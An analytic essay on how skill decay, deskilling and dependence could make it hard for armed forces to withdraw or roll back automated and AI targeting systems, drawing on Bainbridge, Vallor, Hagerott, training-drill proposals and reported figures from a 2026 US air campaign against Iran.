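# Skill Atrophy and Dependence as Barriers to Reversing Military Automation

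## Automation, manual skill and what reversal means

Military automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that people in the armed forces used to do. Navigating, steering, aiming guns and sorting possible targets have all been automated to some degree. Suppose a commander orders an air-defence crew to switch off the software that labels radar tracks as friendly, hostile or unknown. The switch works, but the software was in use before anyone in the crew joined, and nobody on shift has ever labelled a track without it. The order may leave the commander with a slower crew or with no working air defence, and testing the switch would not show which.

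### The terms

Automation covers much more than autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which binds US forces, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It counts mines, which the American directive does not cover, as well as some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Its definition excludes both weapons that are autonomous only in navigation and software that only advises a human decision-maker. Much of the automation a force might one day want to reverse is therefore not an autonomous weapon. One example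 is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that the US military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

The boundary is partly a matter of policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, which can reportedly run a whole mission alone but which operators have used with a person making the final decision to strike. For skill this difference counts, even though the hardware is identical. An operator who approves every target gets some practice at judging targets, and one who only watches gets less. (The same article reports that the White House has told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the official wording may move.)

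Skill decay is the decline in a person's ability when they stop using a skill. An organisation is deskilled partly when its members' skills decay and partly when newcomers never learn those skills. The air-defence crew shows deskilling without decay, since none of its members had ever learned the manual method. A manual fallback is whatever would let them carry on without the automation: people who know the task, training that keeps them able to do it, and the equipment the manual method needs, which may be as simple as a plotting board and a voice radio.

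A unit is dependent on an automated system if it does the task much worse, or not at all, once the system is gone. Lost skill can cause dependence, but so can other changes, such as having fewer staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. Without the software, even twenty superb analysts would be too few to match that performance, so refresher training would not close the gap.

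### Four meanings of reversal

"Reversing automation" can refer to any of four outcomes, and they leave the task in different hands.

| Outcome | What happens | Who does the task afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A commander stops using a system during operations | Whoever can, or nobody | A captain takes the ship's anti-missile gun out of automatic mode |
| Substitution | One automated system replaces another | A machine | A headquarters changes the AI model inside its targeting software |
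| Backup restoration | Instructors teach the manual skill again for emergencies | A machine, with people in reserve | Navigators learn the sextant while the ship still relies on GPS |
| Rollback | People take the task back as the normal way of doing it | People | Gun crews work out every firing solution by hand and put the computer in a store |

Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. For example, the U.S. Department of Defense requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", and its AI principles add that the department must be able to disengage a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. These requirements make withdrawal technically possible, but they set no standard for what the crew must be able to do next. A weapon could fully satisfy them even if its operators had no idea how to do the job without it. The commander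 could still order the system switched off, but the task would then go undone, which is sometimes acceptable but can be fatal.

Substitution is easy to mistake for a larger reversal. A headquarters that changes suppliers in a week has shown that it can do without the old one, but its staff do no more of the work themselves and need a machine as much as before. Backup restoration does rebuild human skill, though often in a limited number of people and to an emergency standard. A navy whose officers can fix a ship's position by the stars on a clear evening has not shown that a fleet could navigate that way for a month under fire.

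A force may leave a task automated for decades because nobody can do it by hand any more, or because the machine does it better. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots on American carriers keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the correct attitude for clearing the deck, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. The navy has good reason to keep that arrangement however skilled its pilots are, so the absence of rollback there is not evidence of lost skill.

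### Bainbridge's ironies

The standard account of how automation reduces people's ability to work without it comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The machine now does the routine work that used to maintain the operator's skills.

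Bainbridge then argues that an expert who takes over a process after a long time only monitoring it may perform like a novice. Physical skill fades without use, especially the fine adjustment of strength and timing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Worse, when the readings swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

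Bainbridge argues that knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which past training cannot teach them. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has not had this preparation, so even a fully skilled operator starts at a disadvantage. The same problem applies to withdrawing automation in the middle of an operation, when the commander may be asking people to take over a situation that only the machine has been tracking.

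Monitoring does not keep a person ready either. According to wartime and post-war vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. She also called checking a computer's decisions as they come "an impossible task" for a person if the designer installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can.

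Two of her remarks apply beyond the individual operator. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This is deskilling, and she described it before most armed forces had much automation. She also observed that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest spending on human training, whereas a budget officer would tend to see their reliability as a reason to spend less.

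She proposed modest remedies, either a short period of hands-on control in every shift or simulator practice where that is impossible. Simulators are limited because nobody can program a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended that a plant shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, because someone or something has to keep it stable, and a battery under missile attack is more like the aircraft than the plant. Military crews also face deliberate interference, which process engineers rarely do. The U.S. Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon system failure. In war, an opponent who learns that a crew is helpless without its machine has a reason to target the machine.

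Bainbridge argued from other people's experiments and did not measure how fast skills decay. Some experiments support her. Strauch's 2017 tribute, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites research by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand noticed failures better than people monitoring an automated one. Other results are mixed. Bainbridge herself reported that control was better by hand when there was only a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. Strauch found 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by late 2016, and regards the problems as unsolved. This shows that people in aviation and industry have often recognised the pattern, but not how large the effect is in a gun crew or on a ship's bridge.

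Military writers have since adopted the argument largely unchanged. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, argues that a person who only approves a machine's actions gets bored, stops paying attention, and over time loses the skill to supervise it meaningfully. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the US National Defense University, describe an earlier stage. Once software filters and ranks the information before anyone sees it, the officer gradually shifts from making decisions to supervising them, and questions the system less as it continues to perform well. They describe these effects as measurable but provide no data.

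### Hand skill, procedure and judgement

"Skill" in these arguments covers at least three abilities. Hand skill is the trained movement and timing needed for tasks such as landing an aircraft on a carrier or bringing a ship alongside a pier. Procedural skill is knowing the steps of a task and their order, for example how to work out a position from a sextant reading. Judgement is working out what is happening and what to do when the steps do not fit, such as when a radar track behaves somewhat like both an airliner and an attacker.

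The division resembles the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Strauch regards Rasmussen as perhaps the strongest influence on Bainbridge. In Rasmussen's scheme, people fall back on knowledge-based thinking when practised responses and known rules no longer suffice, and if they know little about the system, their improvised actions can have unexpected consequences. Bainbridge pointed out that the same part of a task may require different types of skill at different times, depending on how uncertain the situation is. A helmsman can steer by hand in open water with little thought, for example, but needs judgement in a crowded strait at night.

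The distinction is still worth keeping because the three abilities need different kinds of practice and may fade at different rates. Practising fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic simulator or the real equipment. A checklist can help someone who half-remembers a procedure, if they have time to read it. Judgement is harder to maintain. Bainbridge thought that training for unfamiliar faults had to teach general strategies, using rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee, and she found it odd to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence". A study showing that sailors quickly recover a procedure is therefore weak evidence that officers recover the judgement that went with it.

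### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. They find the bias among highly trained users, including airline pilots, and trace part of it to organisational habits. In their comparison, the US Army tended to trust the Patriot missile system itself, while the US Navy tended to trust the crews operating its Aegis combat system.

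Automation bias is a different problem from skill loss, though writers often mention them together. A biased operator may be fully capable of doing the task but fail to check the machine's output, and such an operator performs well when the machine is switched off. A deskilled operator may deeply distrust the machine and still be unable to do the task without it. The distinction matters for reversal because withdrawing the machine removes the occasion for automation bias but exposes skill loss for the first time.

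The causes overlap, which explains some of the confusion. A machine that is nearly always right gives people little reason to check it and few chances to practise. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Workload also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency sets in when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A busy operator can become complacent even about a task they learned thoroughly and practised last week. Skill loss can also add to automation bias, because a person who cannot do the task has no independent answer to compare with the machine's.

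The best direct military evidence on automation bias reveals little about skill. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a survey with a target-identification task. The cadets made a first identification unaided, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. They were less prone to automation bias than a similar group from the general public. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The survey took a median of twelve minutes, and its participants were students rather than experienced operators. It measured how well they weighed advice on one occasion. It did not test whether they could still identify targets after five years of having software do it for them, and that cannot be inferred from how well they weigh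 advice.

People can also err by rejecting a machine that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had overridden a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Returning a task to people therefore does not guarantee fewer mistakes, even when they are well practised.

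How hard does the loss of manual skill make it to reverse military automation, and can commanders still withdraw autonomous systems if their troops cannot fight without them?

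## The case that lost skill locks automation in

One argument is that the loss of skill reinforces itself. Each year of automation makes it harder to return to manual work, and a force that waits long enough loses the option even if no one decided to give it up. A former naval officer, a philosopher, several defence analysts and a number of AI risk researchers have argued versions of this. Each describes part of the mechanism, and the parts fit together well enough to present as a single loop.

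### How the loop runs

Suppose an air-defence crew has older members who can still label radar tracks by hand. When labelling software arrives, the crew keeps practising the manual method, but less often, because practice takes time away from learning the new system. The older members' skill fades, at a rate that experiments have measured for some tasks, and the crew does worse in the yearly manual exercise. The training command could respond by ordering more practice. It could also decide that the manual method is no longer worth teaching, which is easier to defend at a budget meeting because the software has worked all year. The command then cuts the course to a lecture and later drops it.

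When a course ends, its instructors retire or take other jobs. This is damaging because, as the philosopher Shannon Vallor writes in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), most theories of expertise hold that people become expert through repeated practice and correction by experts. A manual preserves the steps of a procedure, but a trainee also needs someone to watch and point out mistakes. A school that reopens after a year can rehire its old staff, but after twenty years it has to find someone to train the instructors.

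When a force orders new consoles, designers ask the users what they need, and no user asks for a manual plotting mode that nobody on the crew can operate. Leaving the mode out saves money and testing. Restoring manual plotting later takes new hardware as well as training, and on a ship the hardware may have to wait for the next refit.

Mark Hagerott, a former US Navy nuclear engineer and later chancellor of the North Dakota University System, draws on his experience to describe this stage in Dakota Digital Academy's late 2023 essay *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*. He recalls technicians who understood most of a ship's critical systems and could deal with their failures. Modern ships depend on so many networked digital devices that he calls it "impracticable" to rebuild the human skills that would back up many of their systems. He borrows the idea of lock-in from historians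 of technology, in which early choices gather momentum until changing course becomes all but impossible. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard.

Dependence on automation can become a reason for more of it. A crew that cannot label tracks by hand has a stronger case for buying better software, which then leaves the crew less to do by hand. Hagerott describes this in navigation, where easy access to GPS positions deskills operators, "who grow yet more reliant on electronic systems in a reinforcing cycle".

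Skills may even begin to decline before the machine arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years learning it, and their employers have less reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machine more necessary. The paper's argument concerns the civilian economy, but an officer drawing up a ten-year training budget has the same incentive to spend less on these skills.

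The loss of judgement can be harder to see. Staff officers learn to weigh evidence and plan operations largely by doing it, so there may be no course to cancel or budget to defend. Guthrie, writing for an Australian Army site in 2026, shares Annett and Giordano's concern about officers who only supervise, and fears that they will become "validators rather than thinkers". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar case about commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, starting from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's term *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. They argue that commanders develop this ability through education, operational experience and repeated independent decisions, and that AI changes the conditions for all three.

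Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took the concern to a wider policy audience in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The essay is about what happens to military decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon builds AI into both operations and training. Training matters for the loop because exercises are where a peacetime officer would normally practise without help, and they lose that function if the same software runs there too.

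These arguments about how an organisation is likely to behave are plausible, and the pattern will be familiar to anyone who has watched a budget cut fall on an unused capability. But the loop implies both that skill declines and that the decline becomes progressively harder to undo. A simple calculation shows which of the loop's steps would have to cause the second effect.

### What turnover does by itself

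A force can lose a skill through staff turnover even if nobody who learned it forgets it. Suppose that 15% of operators leave each year, that the leavers are a random sample, and that nobody teaches their replacements the manual method. The share of the original operators still serving after *n* years is then 0.85 to the power *n*. In a branch of 200 operators who all knew the method, about 39 (20%) would remain after ten years and 8 (4%) after twenty.

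| Operators leaving each year | Still serving after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 15% | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 25% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |

The rates are invented, and real careers would change the shape of the curve. Many people leave at the end of a first contract, while those who have stayed ten years often stay longer for the pension, so a real force would probably keep more veterans at year twenty than the formula predicts. Some of those veterans will have been promoted to posts where they no longer work at a console. The calculation also assumes that everyone who once learned the skill still has it, which overestimates the ability of someone who last used it two decades ago. But a force can recover some of the skill by recalling reservists or hiring retired operators as contractors, and a few newcomers may learn the method informally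 from older colleagues.

By the same calculation, turnover can restore a skill as fast as it removes one, which is a problem for the lock-in argument. If the school reopens in year twenty and teaches every newcomer, more than half the operators will know the method after five years and about 80% after ten. If the loss is hard to reverse, something other than turnover must have changed in the meantime.

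Lost skill could lock automation in by leaving a force without instructors. In a branch of 200 operators that takes in 30 newcomers a year, eight veterans could probably teach the newcomers, provided they could still do the task themselves. With no veterans left, the school cannot open until the force finds teachers elsewhere. Falling from 200 skilled operators to eight is therefore a less serious barrier to reversal than falling from eight to none. A force could insure against losing the last eight by paying for a handful of posts. The other possible barriers are equipment that no longer has a manual mode and a staff that has become too small for manual work, and teaching fixes neither of them.

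### Vallor on moral skill

Vallor applies the loop to knowing when the use of force is right, an ability that armed forces rarely list as a skill. She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues such as courage and honesty by practising them, at first under the guidance of someone who already has them. This practice produces moral skill, the practical knowledge that lets a soldier see quickly what to do in a situation without working through a rulebook. The skill does not guarantee that a soldier will act well, but a soldier without it will fail even with good intentions. Vallor uses "moral deskilling" to mean a profession's loss of this skill when machines take over the decisions in which its members used to practise it.

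She does not think a human supervisor prevents this, especially one who has a fraction of a second for each veto and dozens or hundreds of drones to watch. In one of her examples, software detects an intrusion into a government network and asks a person for permission to counter-attack. To deserve the authority to refuse, that person needs experience making such decisions, which nobody can get in a service where people no longer make them. If she is right, the loss of skill also makes it harder to decide when to withdraw an autonomous weapon, because a commander deciding whether it is behaving unacceptably needs the judgement that officers have had fewer chances to develop because of the weapon.

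Vallor argues that the loss of human moral skill would matter even if machines one day applied force more ethically than people do, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin hopes. She offers no measurements. She calls whether a given technology deskills its users "an empirical question" and notes that computers have so far given many workers more demanding jobs. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, says the same technologies could either erode or raise people's moral skills, though market and cultural forces do not currently favour raising them. More than a decade later, Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, still argues from the nature of virtue, saying that soldiers acquire it through repetition on the job and will slacken once autonomous weapons do the work.

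Her 2013 discussion of reversal is short and does not treat lost skill as a barrier. She calls a wholesale retreat from automated warfare "theoretically possible and perhaps even ideal", but doubts that proposing it is useful, because automated methods are so expedient that armed forces will want to keep them. She prefers to confine automation to tasks in which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to preserve room for moral practice everywhere else.

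Sigurd Hovd, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disputes the premise that moral skill in war comes only from war. Vallor (2015) argues that soldiers cannot acquire military virtues in a classroom "or even in a simulator". Hovd replies in *Tools of war and virtue* (2023) that most modern soldiers would then never have acquired them, since few see enough combat to form a habit. Vallor herself admires Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. To explain Thompson's conduct, Hovd points to his upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and to his years in the scouts and the Episcopal church. One biography cannot settle where moral skill comes from, but Hovd's objection to the premise is strong. If soldiers bring much of their moral sense from civilian life,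 every intake of recruits renews it, whatever the force has automated. Hovd still takes ethical deskilling seriously, but he thinks it is more likely to come from changes in what military institutions can do than from individuals failing to develop the right character.

Other kinds of judgement may be harder to renew. A former US deputy assistant secretary of defense argues in Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost* that future recruits will have used generative AI at every stage of their education, and may arrive without the habits of critical thinking that national security work requires. This is a forecast, and most of the people it describes are still at school. If it is right, the loop would extend beyond the armed forces, because refresher training cannot restore habits that recruits never had.

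### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a similar loop at the scale of a whole society, ending in what it calls enfeeblement. People hand over more and more tasks to AI because it is convenient. This makes the world faster and more complicated, and people can then keep up only by relying on AI even more. With little reason to learn anything, they eventually lose the know-how to run their own civilisation. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect "a gradual slide into dependence" and compare the result to the film *WALL-E*. In a fictional scenario that follows, people become so dependent that it is "intractable to reverse this process".

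The passage on enfeeblement is part of a discussion of companies and the civilian economy. For war, Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason for handing over control, one that does not depend on lost skill. In their account, AI speeds up combat until people can no longer assess the battlefield in time, and commanders who would prefer less automation keep it because they do not trust their opponents to hold back. A reader can combine the two passages to argue that armies will both fall behind the machines and lose the skill to do without them, but they do not make that argument about armies.

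Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and would have less reason to do so if machines filled those roles. Two of the four incentives they list for adopting AI in the economy bear on lost skill. One is anticipatory disinvestment, which means investing less in human skills because AI is expected to replace them. The other is competition. Organisations that hold out against automation "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", so a general who kept the manual course open might lose to one who closed it. They conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

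They support this with economic theory and historical examples, such as states extending schooling and political rights when they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They present no case of an organisation trying and failing to take a task back from machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that the scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Anticipatory disinvestment depends especially on that assumption. If a promised system arrives late or works badly, cutting the course will be a visible mistake, and most of the old instructors will still be available to correct it.

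### Which links have evidence behind them

The first link, falling practice, has less support than one would expect. Software clearly does a great deal of targeting work now. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about one every minute and a half, far too fast for a staff to build each target file by hand. But that rate doesn't show how much manual targeting the same staff still practise between operations, and the Pentagon may not know. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported "scant evidence" that the department was taking steps to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring the effects on them.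 For other tasks, the loop may hardly have started. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions whether the US military can soon become the "AI-first" force its leaders want. Recording the hours each unit spends working without its software would cost little and would show where practice is falling.

Researchers have measured skill decay directly, but the newer findings on AI come mostly from studies of civilians and often concern something other than skill loss. Washington Technology cites Wharton researchers who found that people follow a language model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which is automation bias. Just Security mentions a more relevant study, which suggests that continuous exposure to AI might deskill doctors who perform endoscopies.

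Hagerott's examples need the same care. He cites the US Navy's report on the loss of the minesweeper USS *Guardian*, which attributed the loss to the crew relying too heavily on GPS and digital charts and not checking their position by eye. That failure to check doesn't show whether the officers could have fixed the position if they had tried. He also attributes the two Boeing 737 crashes that killed 346 people to over-automation and the deskilling of pilots. Hendrycks and colleagues instead blame inadequate testing and pilot training, and if the pilots were never taught the relevant skills, the crashes aren't evidence of skill lost through disuse.

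Militaries do close courses, but closing one evidently does not commit a force to the rest of the sequence. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation, then reversed its decision after 15 years. Hagerott reports that the older radio navigation systems were "all but disestablished" in the decade before he wrote, but the US Army never stopped requiring new officers to find their way on land without GPS.

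The evidence for the loss of instructors is even weaker. Vallor's limited point about expertise is sound, but none of these writers counts the instructors left in any military trade or identifies a school that failed to reopen because it lacked them. This loss is also the easiest step in the lock-in to prevent, for the reason the turnover example gives.

Missing manual modes may do more than lost skill to prevent reversal, because training can't make up for a control that the ship does not have. The evidence here is mainly the testimony of one experienced engineer. Hagerott suggests a partial remedy, which sailors on his ship called the "Get-Home Box". This manual fallback bypasses the advanced electronics so that a crew can steer with simple electrical signals and return to port on auxiliary propulsion. He also describes using a key on ships with the Aegis combat system to cut the firing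 signal when the computer acted on its own. The key stops the computer from firing but provides no manual fallback, and a navy that wanted both would have to write both into the contract before the ship was built.

Hagerott warns of lock-in but insists that the trend is a choice. He recalls that 19th-century navies delayed buying fast steamships and favoured more dependable hybrids of steam and sail, and that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US nuclear fleet, chose highly trained reactor crews over a cheaper system that relied more on computers. He wants the Pentagon to slow the deployment of AI that displaces human skill, retire proven stand-alone equipment more slowly, and bring back selected manual training. The former official writing in Just Security proposes deciding in advance which skills the country can afford to lose, so that it does not lose the others by default.

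Competition between armed forces is the hardest link to break by any of these means, and it has the least to do with lost skill. Hagerott himself accepts that missile combat will probably still require speed and that some highly automated systems are worth the risk. Even if a navy kept every instructor and every manual mode, its captains would leave the software on if missiles arrived faster than a well-drilled crew could plot them.

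## The case that skill can be rebuilt or is not the main obstacle

The captains in the last example keep the software on although nobody aboard has lost any skill. Such cases are one reason to doubt that lost skill is what prevents forces from reversing automation. Another is that a force can keep or rebuild a skill if it is willing to pay for the practice. Some of the skills soldiers have stopped practising may also not be worth that cost. Someone who thinks a force can choose whether to keep its skills will expect rollback to be possible, while someone who thinks the pace of war is the main obstacle will expect it to be very hard, because more training would not help.

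### Drawing a competence line

Each pass through the loop depends on someone's decision. The training command that cut its manual course to a lecture, for example, could have kept the course. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Reid (2026) proposes that the US Army make such decisions deliberately by drawing a "competence line". The Army would sort tasks into those that should move to machines, those that people and machines should do together, and those that soldiers must still be able to do without a machine. Commanders would then train and assess soldiers according to these categories.

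Dorothy Reid supports military AI. She wants the Army to sense, decide and strike faster than its enemies, and she praises the 18th Airborne Corps for using Maven to find and rank threats. But she worries about times when the systems are "wrong, unavailable, or insufficient". A unit needs people who can do the task alone when the software is unavailable, and someone who knows the subject well enough to notice when it is wrong. Stenson, writing for the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence, gives a small example of such an error. An AI tool used an outdated manual to write a test question on Army doctrine, and the user caught the mistake only because they were an expert on the topic.

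The air-defence crew, for example, might let the software pass track data to neighbouring units and label tracks in crowded airspace, with the crew checking the labels. Every operator would also have to be able to label a handful of nearby tracks with the software off. That standard is far below what the software achieves, but it would keep the crew from being helpless without it.

Sorting a whole army's tasks this way would be a large job. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, a study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, looked at 131 officer specialties and found none that AI leaves untouched. In some, existing tools could heavily affect as much as 64% of the daily workload. The tasks would also need to be sorted again when the model changes, because a new model may fail at different tasks from the old one. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's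 January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

### Drills and tests without the machine

The crew could practice on recorded air traffic whose identities the instructor already knows. They would label one batch of tracks with the software off, a similar batch with it on, and another with it on after the instructor has planted some wrong labels. The score with the software off measures how well the crew can work manually, and the gap between that score and the score with the software working normally measures dependence. The planted errors test for automation bias. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (*The Atlantic*, October 2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah recommends regular drills in which people must challenge the machine, much as airline pilots return to the simulator.

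The unaided batch is essential because good results with a machine can hide poor skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An unrestricted chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, and a tutoring program that made students work through the problems raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than students who had never used it, while the tutoring group showed no such loss. The students were learning the material for the first time, so they are more like recruits who never learn the manual method than veterans who forget it. The result also suggests that software design matters. In training, for example, a radar console could withhold its label until the operator enters one.

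No armed force appears to have published how much training time such drills take. If a targeting cell works 220 days a year and spends four of them without its software, the drills take just under 2% of its working time. Monthly drills would take about 5.5%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the instructors, the recordings and the upkeep of older equipment. A commander whose unit is graded on its speed with Maven would also see each day without the software as lost practice. Reid's plan therefore depends on the Army counting the unaided score towards a unit's readiness rating. Otherwise, units will cut the drills first in a busy year.

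Appiah argues that skills held in reserve often "don't need to be universal; they just need to exist somewhere in the system", which would reduce the training needed to preserve them. He thinks a few sailors who can use a sextant may be enough to guide a fleet that has lost its satellites. This works where one expert can serve many people, as a navigator serves everyone on a ship, but less well for tasks such as targeting that need many skilled people at once.

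It is uncertain whether the drills work. There seems to be no published trial comparing units that regularly practise without their AI tools with units that do not. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) reports on a year-long study that uses virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. The study was still under way in June 2026, and it concerns the effect of the aids, not whether practice undoes that effect. For now, Reid's plan rests on common sense and on older examples, such as the sextant and exercises without GPS.

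### Speed and scale in the Iran campaign

Even if drills gave every officer on a targeting staff perfect manual skill, the old method would still be slow, because that skill would improve only the analysis, which took little of the staff's time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and about 3% analysing it (quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank).

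There is also more data than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. People don't need to examine every image, but a person or a machine has to decide which ones to skip.

The old tools may be disappearing too. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data. A staff returning to the old method would need those systems back, and the people who knew how to move information between them.

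The main evidence that machine-assisted targeting now outpaces manual work comes from Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day American air campaign against Iran in 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the total at a conference, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. He gave another figure under oath in June, which IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* cited as evidence of the role of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. The government filed his statement to defend gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, so it had a reason to stress the military's reliance on the site. Al-Monitor (2026) reports an outside estimate from CSIS. Kane and Chaudhry give the highest figure, which they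 take from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

| Claimed rate | Who produced the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Press reports, repeated by CSIS and Kane and Chaudhry | Targets struck (CSIS) or targets generated and prioritised (Kane and Chaudhry) |
| 2,000 within 96 hours | Stanley, in a sworn statement | Targets, with one munition for each |
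| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | CSIS, as reported by Al-Monitor | Targets in the US strike campaign |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Stanley, at a conference | Targets over the whole campaign, or about 340 a day |
| 5,000 in one day | Manson's book, as cited by Kane and Chaudhry | Apparently what the system can do, not strikes carried out |

The 5,000 figure needs particular care. CSIS cites the same book for a different claim, by an unnamed official, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image-recognition software. No reported day of the Iran campaign came close to 5,000 strikes.

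None of these figures isolates Maven's contribution. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, Al-Monitor reports. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or even days, with people making the final decisions. Craig Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. These accounts are useful, but they are not measurements. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, also warn that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

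The comparisons with the past are also inconsistent. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say only that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they are right, American forces reached a substantial fraction of the 2026 pace more than two decades earlier, without Maven and with far more staff.

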